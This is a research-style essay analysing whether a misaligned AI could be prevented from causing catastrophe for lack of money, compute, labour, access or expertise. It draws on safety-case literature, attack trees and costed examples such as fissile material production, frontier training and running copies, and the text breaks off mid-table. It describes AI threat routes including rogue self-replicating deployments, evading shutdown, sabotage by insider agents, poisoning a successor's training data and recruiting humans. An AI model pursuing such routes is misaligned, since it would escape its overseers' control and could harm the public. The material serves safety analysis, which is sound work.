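# Resource-gated, access-gated and skill-gated harms in arguments that an AI could not cause catastrophe

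## What does an argument from limited resources claim?

The argument from limited resources is that an AI system is safe because, even if it pursued harmful goals, it could not obtain enough money, computing power ("compute") or human labour to cause a catastrophe. It is useful to developers because nobody yet has a dependable way to verify a trained system's goals, and those goals would matter less if the system could not do serious damage. The argument's strength depends on the harm. A shortage of money does more to prevent catastrophes that would take a large budget than those that require entry to a particular building, an account with the right permissions, or knowledge that few people have.

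### Safety cases and the inability argument

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes a safety case as an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for the setting in which it will operate. Safety cases developed in energy, petrochemicals and transport after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, when critics doubted that fixed design rules made companies think hard enough about their own hazards. Reviewers presume the system is unsafe until the developer's argument persuades them. As a sample objective, Buhl and colleagues suggest keeping the annual probability of an event that kills 1,000 or more people below one in ten million. They also report a persistent criticism that good safety cases are very hard to write or review, so a bad one can give false comfort.

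*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) centres on the contrast between aircraft engineers, who build to a specification, and AI developers, who train a model and find out afterwards what it can do. A claim that an AI model cannot do something is therefore harder to support, and it rests mostly on tests.

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, sort the available arguments into four kinds, using the question of why a robber will not steal a diamond. The robber might be an infant who cannot walk (inability). He might be in jail (control), or he might be a person who does not steal (trustworthiness). Or the head of a security service might vouch for the diamond (deference). An inability argument, then, is an argument that a system is safe because it lacks the capability to cause the harm, even if it tried. In the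 standard form it runs as follows:

1. A red team, meaning a group that plays the adversary, identifies strategies by which users or the AI system itself could cause an unacceptable outcome if nothing restricted them.
2. The red team designs proxy tasks. These are safe stand-ins, chosen so that a system that fails them could not carry out the strategies.
3. The system fails the proxy tasks even after fine-tuning, which is extra training on, for example, human demonstrations of the task.
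4. Fine-tuning reliably brings out whatever ability the system has.
5. The system stays incapable throughout the deployment period, even as it learns or people modify it.
6. The red team is good enough at finding strategies, compared with the users and AI systems whose part it plays.

Fine-tuning is included because a system may fail a test for reasons other than lacking the ability. The testers may have prompted it badly, or a more advanced system may be hiding what it can do. The sixth condition is probably the hardest to meet, since no red team thinks of everything. Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, make the same point about threat modelling in general, that there is no agreed procedure for showing that a list of dangerous capabilities is complete.

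Someone who argues from limited resources claims that an AI could not cause a given harm because the harm requires money, compute and labour that the AI lacks. Google DeepMind's safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro has the same form, but concerns capabilities instead of resources. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), the company argued that a misaligned AI (one whose objectives differ from those its developers intended) would need both stealth at the level of the best humans and situational awareness to cause severe harm, and that the model fell short on at least one of the two.

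### The version about resources

An acquisition-based inability claim is an inability argument whose central premise is that the system cannot acquire enough resources for the harm. Written out, it has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Every route to the harm requires at least an amount C of resources.
2. The system cannot acquire that amount within the period considered, T.
3. Therefore the system cannot cause the harm within T.

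A route is one way of bringing about the harm, with its own list of required inputs. The argument is valid if the system starts with nothing. In practice it starts with whatever its developer or user gave it, its endowment, and that has to go into the sum. If E is the endowment and A(T) is the most the system could acquire in the period, the argument needs

E + A(T) < C.

C is the minimum over all routes to catastrophe, so a single overlooked route that requires few resources is enough to defeat the argument. A(T) grows with the length of the period and the skill of the system, so any such claim holds only for a limited time.

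The claim is also weaker than a standard inability argument. Clymer and colleagues want the system to be harmless even on unmonitored servers with substantial compute. An acquisition-based claim instead depends on the system being short of resources, and on whatever keeps it that way, such as prices, identity checks, fraud teams and the police.

METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier AI models, has published reasoning close to this form. In 2023 it introduced the term "autonomous replication and adaptation" for the abilities that an AI agent would need to acquire and manage resources, evade shutdown and adapt to new challenges (METR, 2024). In its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5, METR stated a hedged version of the first premise, that rapid takeover by AI "likely requires" a system to maintain infrastructure, acquire resources and evade shutdown. The second premise appears in its later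 evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, another OpenAI model. METR judged that, if progress stayed on trend, agents developed over the following six months were unlikely to be able to "acquire, maintain and defend" what they would need to operate independently of humans.

The evidence behind that judgement was indirect. METR measured how long a software task would take a human when the model succeeded at it half the time, and got about 2 hours 42 minutes. Extending the past trend on aggressive assumptions gave 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. This was still below 20 hours, which METR treated as an upper bound and as too little for a catastrophic risk of this kind. METR also argued that agents do worse in messy real settings than on benchmarks. Agents able to solve hour-long coding problems had made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine, and METR argued that a system hiding from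 law enforcement and fraud prevention would need to be far more reliable. This reasoning is reasonable, but it infers the ability to get and keep resources from programming tests, and the forecast period has since ended.

A newer assessment, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), is less reassuring about the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. METR concluded that these agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but lacked the means to make them highly robust. It expected the plausible robustness to rise substantially within months. On that reading, the "maintain and defend" part of the second premise held better in early 2026 than the "acquire" part.

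### Why the claim concerns misaligned systems

Balesni and colleagues split the risk from scheming (the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals) into three factors: the probability that a system can scheme, that it will if it can, and that it causes an unacceptable outcome if it does. They use "harm inability" to mean an argument that the third factor is small even when nobody tries to stop the system. An acquisition-based claim is one way to make that argument. Someone making this claim assumes the worst about the system's goals and then considers what the system could acquire by its own efforts.

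Human misuse is a different question because the human brings some of the inputs. A person who wants to misuse an AI model may already have savings, a legal identity, a pair of hands and perhaps a job in a laboratory, so the model has to supply only what is missing. Evidence that the model could never earn a million dollars doesn't show whether it could help someone who has a million dollars but lacks instructions. Balesni and colleagues treat misuse as out of scope for this sort of reason, and METR left it out of its assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Clymer and colleagues do cover it, but their red team must also work out who the malicious actors might be and what resources they are likely to have.

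The boundary is not always clear, because an AI system might collaborate on its own initiative with people who want to build weapons, as Clymer and colleagues mention. The partners' money and laboratory would then count towards A(T), so a claim about the misaligned system has to cover resources it could gain by recruiting people as well as by earning or stealing.

### What the first premise takes for granted

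The first premise is about the resources a harm would require, but it also assumes that the harm is limited by something the system lacks and must acquire. If that assumption is false, C may be close to zero, and the second premise can be true even if no one is any safer.

METR saw the gap in its own argument. Its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max notes that AI systems might contribute to a takeover without any rogue replication, by sabotaging work at AI developers or at other institutions that make heavy use of AI agents. An agent that already writes a company's code doesn't need to acquire money to sabotage that code. The earlier GPT-5 evaluation listed strategic sabotage as a separate threat from replication. This seems right, since evidence about whether an agent can acquire resources does not bear on the inputs it has from the start.

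Someone defending the premise could reply that sabotage is not itself the catastrophe, and that a system trying to take over would still need resources later. That may be true, but the reply works only if the safety case also covers what happens after the period T. METR worries that undetected sabotage would leave people less able to prevent a later takeover, and one of the scenarios in Balesni and colleagues is an AI system that poisons its successor's training data. In both cases the decisive act happens during T, but the large damage comes after it.

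The DeepMind-style argument has the same kind of weak point. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) presents a similar case for a coding agent as a tree of claims. One claim is that harm requires situational awareness, and the paper lists a "defeater", or reason to doubt the claim, which is that a misaligned AI without situational awareness can still cause harm. The matching defeater for the acquisition-based version would be that a misaligned AI that has acquired nothing can still cause harm. The paper predicts that any future version of its case will drop the inability part altogether.

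### Missing affordances

The second premise has its own difficulty. Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, in *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, use the word "affordances" for the resources and opportunities an AI system has for influencing the world, such as an internet connection. They distinguish a system's contextual capabilities, what it could do right now with its present affordances, from its reachable capabilities, which also include what it could do with affordances it might eventually obtain. For example, GPT-4 may be unable to add two six-digit numbers, but if it can browse the web, it can find a calculator.

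An argument from limited resources claims that a system is safe because of its contextual capabilities alone: it has no money or servers of its own, so it cannot do much. In a footnote, Balesni and colleagues warn that arguments from missing affordances become hard to sustain as systems approach autonomy, because a highly autonomous system could gain the affordances itself without its deployer intending it. They contrast this with the claim that GPT-2, an early language model, cannot process audio, which follows from the model's architecture and training data.

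The warning does not refute an acquisition-based claim, which is already about what the system could get rather than what it has, but it does raise the standard of evidence. Anyone making the claim has to show that the system would fail to obtain what it lacks today, not just list what it lacks. Clymer and colleagues doubt that this will remain possible for long. They rate inability arguments from capability tests as practical and potentially strong but weak on scalability. For example, they suggest that a system able to automate half of cognitive work could probably also replicate at a profit on the internet.

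### Six inputs and three classes

A single number C treats every requirement as if it had a price. Real routes need several different things, and an actor who has plenty of one may be stuck for want of another. An input is anything a harm requires, and six kinds cover most cases:

| Input | Meaning | Class of harm if this is what the actor lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Funds the actor can spend | Resource-gated |
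| Compute | Processing hardware the actor can use | Resource-gated |
| Labour | Hours of ordinary work that many people could do | Resource-gated |
| Physical access | The ability to enter a place or handle a material | Access-gated |
| Privileged position | Permissions, authority or trust that let an actor do what outsiders cannot | Access-gated |
| Expertise | Scarce knowledge and skill, including practical know-how that is hard to write down | Skill-gated |

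The limiting input, or gate, is the input whose shortage stops a given actor from causing a given harm when the other inputs are available. Running a very large number of AI copies outside anyone's control is resource-gated, because every copy occupies hardware that someone has to pay for or steal. Poisoning a successor model's training data may cost almost nothing, but it is access-gated, because it requires permission to change the data or a way around that permission. Clymer and colleagues discuss a terrorist who asks a chatbot how to make a biological weapon. That harm is skill-gated if knowledge is the only thing the terrorist lacks.

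Labour and expertise both come from people, but they are different resources. Labour means interchangeable hours. Ten thousand hours of data entry can come from ten people or a thousand, and if one quits, another can take over the same afternoon. Online marketplaces sell such hours, so an actor short of labour is mostly short of money and a way to pay. With expertise, a thousand people who have never done a difficult laboratory procedure can't replace one person who has, and a project can stall when that person leaves. A shortage of expertise becomes a shortage of money if experts can be hired at a known price, but not if they are few, would refuse, or would report the request.

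A harm's class also depends on who is acting. Suppose a weapon requires rare knowledge and a controlled material. The harm is skill-gated for a group that already has the material, but access-gated for an AI system that has the knowledge from its training and cannot handle physical objects. The amount of money the AI system has may not matter.

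## How can one tell which input limits a harm?

One can test whether an input limits a harm by imagining that the actor has plenty of it while everything else stays the same. If the harm becomes feasible, that input was a gate. In the earlier weapon example, supplying the rare knowledge makes the harm feasible for the group that already has the controlled material, but more knowledge doesn't make it feasible for the AI system.

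The other inputs have to stay fixed, including the ones that money could buy. Otherwise the imagined extra money could be used to hire experts and bribe guards, and money would seem to limit almost every harm. Whether an actor really could make those purchases matters a great deal, but that is a separate question about converting one input into another.

### Relaxing one input at a time

Informal versions of the test already exist. *AI and Cheap Weapons*, an essay on how AI could spread dangerous technology, distinguishes weapons whose main cost is technical expertise from weapons whose main cost is physical materials. It argues that even with free expert help, someone building a nuclear weapon would still have to pay for enrichment and large-scale manufacturing. A small group with that help still could not build one, so something other than expertise must be stopping it. The essay describes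 cyberattacks as limited almost entirely by expertise. This seems too broad, because some attacks on computer systems require an insider's account or physical contact with a machine. The gate depends on the route and the actor, and one category of weapon can include routes with different gates.

The test is easy to misread when an actor lacks two inputs. A novice with neither the knowledge nor the material is no closer to the weapon after receiving only one of them. Relaxing one input at a time would then reveal no gate, even though the harm is well out of reach, so the analyst has to relax inputs in pairs. Similarly, if novices in an experiment receive expert advice and still fail, the advice wasn't enough for them, but it may be what a better-equipped group lacks.

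An actor may also have several routes to a harm, each missing a different input. If either more money or a staff account would let the actor cause the harm, then the harm has two gates for that actor. If a safety case covers only money, the actor could still cause the harm by getting a staff account.

"Plenty" is also an idealisation. In practice it helps to know the size of the shortfall, since an actor who needs 10 per cent more money is much closer to having enough than one who needs a thousand times more. If the shortfall is small, a modest price cut could remove it.

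### Inputs that combine and inputs that replace each other

The test works cleanly when no input can stand in for another. Suppose each attempt at a harm requires amounts a₁, a₂, …, aₙ of n inputs, and the actor holds x₁, x₂, …, xₙ. If the inputs combine in fixed proportions, the number of attempts the actor can make is

min(x₁/a₁, x₂/a₂, …, xₙ/aₙ),

rounded down. Only the scarcest input matters, and a surplus of anything else is worthless. Economists call such inputs perfect complements.

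At the other extreme, the inputs replace each other at constant rates, and the harm is feasible whenever

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ ≥ K,

where the weights w are the rates of exchange and K is the total required. These are perfect substitutes. Nothing is a gate in the strict sense here, because enough of any input will make up for a lack of the others.

Most routes to harm involve both substitutes and complements. Compute can often replace hours of human work, if an AI system can do the work, and longer hours can replace extra staff, up to a point. But no amount of compute can replace a signature that only one official can give. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, describes a clear case of complements. A thief can carry out a stolen recipe for training an AI model only with enough compute, data and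 engineering talent. Without them, the thief would have to sell the recipe or use it to fill one specific gap.

Security certification is an example of the additive approach. Evaluators who apply the Common Criteria, an international standard for certifying hardware and software, use a manual called the *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (Common Criteria, 2022) to rate each attack's "attack potential". In *The public domain and the CEM attack potential mismatch*, Ruiz Gualda (2009) lists the five factors in this rating: elapsed time, expertise, knowledge of the target, window of opportunity and equipment. Evaluators give points for each factor and add them up. Developers use the same scale to state how strong an attacker they assumed, and evaluators use it to state how strong an attacker the product resists.

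GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry standards body, sets out the ranges for four of the factors on the general scale:

| Factor | Lowest points | Highest points |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 1 (under a week) | 19 (over six months) |
| Expertise | 0 (layman) | 8 (several experts) |
| Knowledge of the target | 0 (public) | 11 (critical) |
| Window of opportunity | 0 (unlimited) | 10 (difficult) |

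Two attacks that need the same equipment and opportunity can have almost the same score but be open to different people. An attack that takes a layman more than six months with public information scores 19. One that takes several experts less than a week with critical inside knowledge scores 1 + 8 + 11 = 20. A layman who lacks the confidential documents can't make up for that by spending more time.

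The relative weights of the inputs are also a matter of convention. On the general scale, the maximum for time is more than twice the maximum for expertise. Under Common Criteria (2013), smartcard evaluators score an attack twice, once for working out how to do it (identification) and once for carrying it out (exploitation), and add the two scores. In GlobalPlatform's figures, the combined maxima are 16 for time and 13 for expertise, so expertise counts for much more relative to time than on the general scale.

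One feature of the scheme does work like a gate. GlobalPlatform notes that evaluators can mark elapsed time as "not practical" when nobody could exploit the weakness within a useful period. The attack should then be ruled out, however easy it is on the other factors. Otherwise, adding up the scores lets ease on one factor offset difficulty on another, even though an attacker may not be able to make that trade.

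This is a minor criticism of the scheme in its own field, where certifiers want to rank products by how well they resist a range of attackers and a single total is convenient. Certifiers also keep adapting the scheme. For example, ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025), guidance from the EU's cybersecurity agency, lists access to samples of the product as a separate factor. But a total cannot show that a given AI system is unable to cause a given harm, because two actors with the same total may lack different inputs.

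### Every route and every reachable bundle

The inequality E + A(T) < C, from the discussion of acquisition-based claims, applies only if every input on the list has a price. The more general condition compares whole lists of inputs.

Let q(r) be the list of what route r requires, with one entry for each of the six inputs. Let a bundle x be a list of what an actor holds at once, in the same order. Money and compute are amounts, while a position or access to a building may be just 1 or 0. A bundle x *covers* a route if every entry in x is at least as large as the matching entry in q(r). Finally, let S(T) be the set of all bundles that the system can reach within the period T, starting from its endowment. A safety argument excludes the harm only if

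for every route r, and every bundle x in S(T), x does not cover q(r).

If a route allows substitution, the analyst can treat each workable mix of inputs as a route of its own.

A route to harm is blocked if the system lacks any one input the route requires, and the missing input can differ from route to route. A safety case might therefore argue that the system lacks the money for one route, a laboratory for another and an administrator's account for a third. Showing only that the system lacks money is not enough unless every route is expensive.

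S(T) contains bundles of inputs rather than a separate maximum for each input, because the same money can't pay for two things. A system that can raise $20,000 could spend it all on compute or all on servers, but not both. Analysts who don't want to work out every combination can assume the system has the maximum of every input at once. This overstates what the system can do, so if the harm is out of reach even on that assumption, it is also out of reach for the actual system.

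Someone still has to write down the routes. Schneier (1999), in *Attack Trees*, popularised a way of doing it. The analyst puts the attacker's goal at the top of a diagram and the ways of achieving it underneath, then breaks each of them into smaller steps. Schneier's example is opening a safe, which a thief could do by picking the lock, learning the combination, cutting the safe open, or having installed it badly in the first place. The branches are of two types:

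- At an OR branch, any one of the options is enough. Its cost is the cost of the cheapest option.
- At an AND branch, the attacker has to complete every step. Its cost is the sum of the steps. To overhear the combination, for instance, the thief has to listen in and also get the owner to say it aloud.

A route is one complete way through the tree. *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (2013), a survey of the field, traces the method to the "threat logic trees" that Weiss introduced in 1991 and counts more than 30 later methods derived from them.

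Because the cost at an OR branch is that of its cheapest option, making one route more expensive helps a defender only until another becomes the cheapest. In Schneier's illustration, the cheapest way into the safe without special equipment is to bribe someone who knows the combination, for $20,000. If the owner pays that person more, so that the bribe rises to $80,000, the cost of the attack rises only to $60,000, because the thief switches to threats. Schneier makes the same point about PGP, a program for encrypting email. An attacker would find it much easier to record the victim's keystrokes than to break the encryption, yet people worried about the length of the encryption keys.

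An attack tree with only dollar costs has the same weakness as the single number C, since it needs a price for every step. Schneier's version avoids this by attaching several values to each step, including amounts and yes-or-no values such as whether the step requires special equipment. The analyst can then look for the cheapest attack that requires no special equipment, which assumes that the attacker has none. Dropping this restriction relaxes the equipment input. A tree with a value for each of the six inputs could represent the full condition.

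No tree guarantees that the list is complete. Schneier suggests giving the tree to a colleague to extend, possibly over several months, and concedes that an attack may still be missing. Clymer and colleagues identified this red-team problem for inability arguments in general, and splitting C into six inputs does not help solve it.

### The same harm for different actors

The routes to a harm may be the same for everyone, but attackers have different combinations of inputs. Schneier argues that an attack tree is useless for decisions until the analyst combines it with a description of the attacker, whose skill, access, money and appetite for risk determine which branches matter. Organised criminals, for example, can afford expensive attacks and will risk prison. Bored graduate students usually won't resort to bribery or blackmail.

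Even the costs in a tree depend on who is acting. O'Reilly's *An Alternative*, a textbook treatment of the method, notes that its estimates assume an attacker who hires other people for each task. It suggests that time estimates may be more useful for an attacker who is personally skilled.

The limiting input differs especially between a human novice, who may lack only knowledge, and an AI system, which may lack only the means to act physically. An experiment in which novices fail without expert help therefore shows what limits novices, but provides little evidence about what would stop an AI.

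RAND (2024) describes attackers directly, in a study of who might steal the weights of an AI model, the numbers that encode what the model has learned. It defines five "operational capacity" categories, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reuse:

| Category | People | Time | Budget | Starting infrastructure and access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | None |
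| OC2 | One capable professional | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal infrastructure, no access to the target |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major infrastructure, no access to the target |
| OC3 (insiders) | Someone within the organisation | Not specified | Much less than the outside group | Significant access to sensitive resources |
| OC4 | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources |
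| OC5 | 1,000, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State-level infrastructure and access built up over decades |

RAND acknowledges that it simplifies by ranking attackers on one scale, although they vary in funding, expertise, workforce, access and infrastructure. Each category on the scale includes the capacities of those below it, so an actor with more of one input in effect has more of all of them. This describes criminal gangs and intelligence agencies reasonably well, because they tend to acquire money, staff and skill together.

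A senior researcher who turns against an employer might have an amateur's budget but better access than a foreign intelligence service. RAND nonetheless puts insiders in its OC3 category with criminal syndicates because, according to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, a robust defence against either takes a similar level of investment, even though the specific measures only partly overlap. This grouping makes sense for planning a security budget, but it doesn't show which input limits each attacker.

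An AI agent's inputs could be even more uneven than a human insider's. It might have professional programming skill and wide permissions on its employer's systems, but almost no money of its own and no body. Placing it in OC1 because it could never raise $1,000 would ignore its skill and access, two of its strongest inputs. RAND advises readers to adapt the categories when a threat differs from the assumed profile, and AI agents will probably differ from it in most cases.

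The ladder can also make small budgets look safer than they are. Experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues judged several types of attack feasible even for OC1, including the use of exposed credentials and badly configured systems. Such attacks succeed mainly because of the defender's mistakes, so the attacker's scale hardly matters. Scale does matter for some other attacks. RAND's earlier assessment found that eight of 38 attack types were probably infeasible for OC1 to OC3 but probably feasible for OC4 or OC5.

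RAND warns that the price of a capability can overstate what an attack costs someone who already has it. An analyst might estimate that a tool for taking over a particular web browser costs $500,000 to buy or develop, but a state agency that has already built up the capability and uses it repeatedly pays far less for one more attack. The same is true of an AI system whose developer has already paid for its training, because the only remaining cost is the compute it uses from then on.

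### Why the most expensive step need not be the gate

Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to measure which parts of major cyberattacks are difficult. For *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025), they surveyed ten of Google's offensive security experts about thirteen attacks from 2010 onwards. Each attack had caused, or could have caused, catastrophic loss of life, serious economic damage or state-level espionage. The thirteen included Stuxnet (2010), the attack on Ukraine's power grid (2015) and the SolarWinds intrusion (2020).

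Each expert estimated, phase by phase, what it would take to repeat two attacks. They assumed the attacker was a security expert of median skill at Google, working without AI tools. For each phase, the expert gave a range for days of human effort, a range for direct expenses such as hardware, and a confidence rating. The experts also estimated the minimum that a sophisticated adversary might need. Seven of the attacks had two reviewers, who could revise their figures after seeing each other's reasoning. The other six had one reviewer, and a second expert then commented anonymously.

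Rodriguez and colleagues converted the human effort into money using a salary of $500,000. They counted a phase as a bottleneck if it took at least 10 per cent of the attack's total cost. The results were:

| Phase | Attacks where it was a bottleneck | Average share of cost | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaponization (preparing the attack tools) | 9 | 35.94% | $206,700 |
| Reconnaissance (studying the target) | 7 | 19.20% | $44,800 |
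| Actions on objectives (what the attacker does once inside) | 5 | 17.60% | $525,000 |
| Exploitation | 4 | 9.82% | $19,300 |
| Delivery | 4 | 8.30% | $15,800 |
| Command and control | 3 | 6.40% | $17,300 |
| Installation | 2 | 3.20% | $8,300 |

The shares add up to about 100 per cent, so they appear to be averages over all the attacks, including those where the phase was not a bottleneck. Bottlenecks were more evenly spread in the large data breaches than in other types of attack. With thirteen cases, one unusual attack can change an average substantially. For example, the average cost of actions on objectives falls from $525,000 to $16,500 without SolarWinds.

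These are useful estimates of where attackers spend their effort, which is what Rodriguez and colleagues wanted. They argue that the main danger from AI in this field is that it will make stages that used to be slow, expensive or difficult fast, cheap or easy. A defender who wants to watch for that needs to know which stages those are. But a bottleneck in their sense is different from a gate.

An expensive phase may still be affordable. An operation with the $1 million budget of RAND's OC3, for example, could pay for average weaponization four times over. A phase that costs almost nothing can still stop the attacker if it requires a password that only three people know. Cost shares don't show this barrier because a count of human-days and expenses leaves out missing permissions.

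Suppose weaponization accounted for 36 per cent of the cost of an attack, and AI made it free. The attack would become newly feasible only for actors whose budgets were between 64 and 100 per cent of the original cost. Richer actors could already afford it, and poorer ones still couldn't. Whether the change matters depends on how many actors are in that range, which can't be determined from weaponization's share of the cost alone.

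Finally, every estimate assumes an attacker with the skill of a median Google security expert. Rodriguez and colleagues had good reason to assume this, because it makes the estimates comparable across attacks. But it also means that the survey measures how much expert time an attack takes, and can't show whether a lack of skill would stop a less expert attacker altogether, as it may for many would-be attackers.

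### A worked example

The following example and its figures are invented to show the method. Someone can cause an outage of an important computer system from outside or from inside. Doing it from outside takes 400 days of expert work and $50,000 of infrastructure. Doing it from inside takes 5 days of expert work and an administrator's position. An AI system can do a day of expert work for $100 of compute, and it can acquire $20,000 in the period considered.

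The outside route costs 400 × $100 + $50,000 = $90,000. The system can't afford it, so that route is excluded. The inside route costs 5 × $100 = $500 and is not excluded if the system holds the position.

Suppose an AI system could cause an outage from outside with plenty of money and no insider position, or from inside with the position and no extra money. Money and the position are then gates on different routes, so the argument for safety has to show that the system can get neither. It fails if the system can obtain the position by paying for it or by hacking.

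If the system already works as an administrator, nothing is left to limit it, and the $20,000 ceiling is no protection. A better estimate of compute prices would be of little use in this example. The inside route stays affordable until a day of AI work costs more than $4,000, forty times the assumed price. The outside route is unaffordable whatever AI work costs, because the infrastructure alone costs more than the system can raise. Checking who holds administrator permissions would settle whether the system can cause the harm.

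The 10 per cent rule for bottlenecks gives a strange result on the inside route, where expert work accounts for the full $500 cost and the position accounts for none of it. The rule counts expert work, which the system can easily afford, as the only bottleneck, and leaves out the position, which is the one thing that might stop the system.

Changing the actor changes the gate. If a human expert earns the $500,000 a year that Rodriguez and colleagues assumed and works 250 days, a day of expert work costs $2,000. The outside route then costs a human group 400 × $2,000 + $50,000 = $850,000. Ruling out any purchase of positions, and assuming that the lone administrator can't hire help, the results are:

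| Actor | Outside route | Inside route | What limits the actor |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI that can raise $20,000, with no position | $70,000 short | Lacks the position | Money or position; either would be enough |
| The same AI, deployed as an administrator | $70,000 short | Feasible for $500 | Nothing |
| Criminal group with $1 million, no insider | Feasible for $850,000 | Lacks the position | Nothing |
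| Human administrator with no expertise and little money | Lacks money and expertise | Lacks expertise | Expertise |

An analyst who drew this as an attack tree with dollar costs would have to put a price on the administrator's position. If the price is zero, the cheapest attack costs the AI $500. If the position is unobtainable, the cheapest attack costs $90,000. An AI with a budget of $20,000 can afford an attack only if the position is priced at $19,500 or less.

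## Which harms need money, compute or labour on a scale that an AI might fail to acquire?

An argument from limited resources works best when every known route to the harm is expensive. In the worked example, access to an administrator's account can reduce the cost of causing an outage to $500, but a uranium enrichment plant is expensive whatever accounts an AI can access. Three projects look expensive enough for the argument to apply: producing the material for a nuclear weapon from scratch, training a model that rivals the best in the world, and running a very large number of copies of a capable model.

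### Producing fissile material

A nuclear weapon needs fissile material, which is uranium or plutonium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, had to produce its own because no supply existed. The Brookings Institution puts the project's spending up to the end of 1945 at $1.89 billion. Wellerstein (2013), in *The price of the Manhattan Project*, converts this to about $30 billion in 2012 dollars and separates "plant", by which he means construction and large one-off purchases, from "operations".

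| Part of the project | Cost (millions, dollars of the time) | Share of total | Plant as a share of this cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge (mainly uranium enrichment) | $1,188 | 63% | 74% |
| Hanford (plutonium production) | $390 | 21% | 87% |
| Special materials, mostly uranium | $103 | 5% | 20% |
| Los Alamos (bomb design) | $74 | 4% | 50% |
| Research and development | $70 | 4% | 91% |
| Government overhead | $37 | 2% | 61% |
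| Heavy water plants | $27 | 1% | 59% |
| Total | $1,890 | 100% | 73% |

About 80 per cent of the Manhattan Project's money went on the plants that produced fissile material, and only 4 per cent on the laboratory that designed the bombs. Wellerstein concludes that the project was arguably more industrial production than scientific research. He makes the same point about wartime Germany, whose scientists were not very far behind in their understanding but never came close to industrial-scale production.

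The main limit on an undertaking like the Manhattan Project is money, together with the labour and materials it pays for. Wellerstein estimates that the project involved around 130,000 people, about one American in a thousand. An AI system that did all the design and research for free would have saved at most $144 million, less than 8 per cent of the total cost.

However, the project spent more than the minimum needed to build a bomb. The United States pursued uranium and plutonium at the same time, used several enrichment methods, and built heavy water plants as a backup. Hanford and Los Alamos together account for only about a quarter of the spending, or roughly $7 billion in 2012 dollars, although this leaves out costs that the two production lines shared. Someone starting today would also know that a bomb can work. But even a programme at a tenth of the cost of Hanford and Los Alamos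 would need around $700 million.

Even with enough money, an AI system would also need a site, uranium ore, and a government that failed to notice the work or allowed it. One reader commented under Wellerstein's essay that in 1941 the reserves of all the world's central banks could not have bought a gram of plutonium. A safety case for this route can therefore appeal to both money and access. Stealing finished material would avoid most of the expense, but it would require physical access.

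### Training a rival frontier model

A misaligned system might try to create a successor that shares its goals and has no human supervisors. If its plan depended on outmatching defenders' models, the successor would have to be about as good as the best models available.

In 2024, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimated that the hardware and energy cost of a leading model's final training run had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016. For several important models, including GPT-4, hardware made up 47 to 67 per cent of the development cost, research staff 29 to 49 per cent, and energy the rest. An AI that did all the research itself would save the staff costs, which are at most about half the total, but would still have to acquire the hardware.

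The final training run is also a small part of what developers spend on compute. They first pay for experiments, generating training data and models they never release. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, with under 10 per cent going to the final runs of released models. Two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their spending when they went public. Over roughly a year, MiniMax spent $141 million, an estimated 22.6 per cent of it on final runs, and Z.ai spent $216 million, an estimated 12.3 per cent of it on final runs.

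Leading AI companies now spend far more on compute. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, including an estimated $5.93 billion or more on training, research and internal use. Epoch AI (2026) reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026.

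At this scale, compute can be a tighter limit than money. Anthropic had $16.3 billion of revenue in those six months and still describes itself as consistently short of compute. It links its recent revenue to capacity it bought 12 to 18 months earlier. Even an AI system that obtained several billion dollars would face the same wait, so it would struggle to assemble a leading developer's hardware within six months.

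A company behind the frontier may not have to spend as much as a leader because, as Denain and Wu point out, it can learn from others which ideas work and skip many of the experiments. If it could skip all of them, then at OpenAI's 2024 ratio it would spend about nine-tenths less on compute. MiniMax's higher share of compute spending on final training runs fits this explanation, and Anthropic has accused MiniMax of training on more than 13 million exchanges with Claude. But Z.ai's share looks more like OpenAI's, and Denain and Wu think three companies are too few to settle the matter. A model that had worked inside a leading laboratory might know more about its methods than either Chinese company did, and would then save more.

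The price therefore depends on how good the successor has to be. A model some way behind the best seems to cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and one that rivals the best costs billions.

### Running a large population of copies

Copying a trained model costs very little, but every running copy occupies hardware. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, give rental prices for the hardware that some open-weight models need. (Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model.) Qwen3.6-27B runs on one A100, an older data-centre chip, for $1 to $2 an hour. The larger Qwen3.5-122B-A10B needs two of the newer H100 chips, for $5 to $8 an hour. If every copy ran all year on hardware of its own, the bills would be:

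| Model | 1,000 copies for a year | 1 million copies for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | $9–18 million | $9–18 billion |
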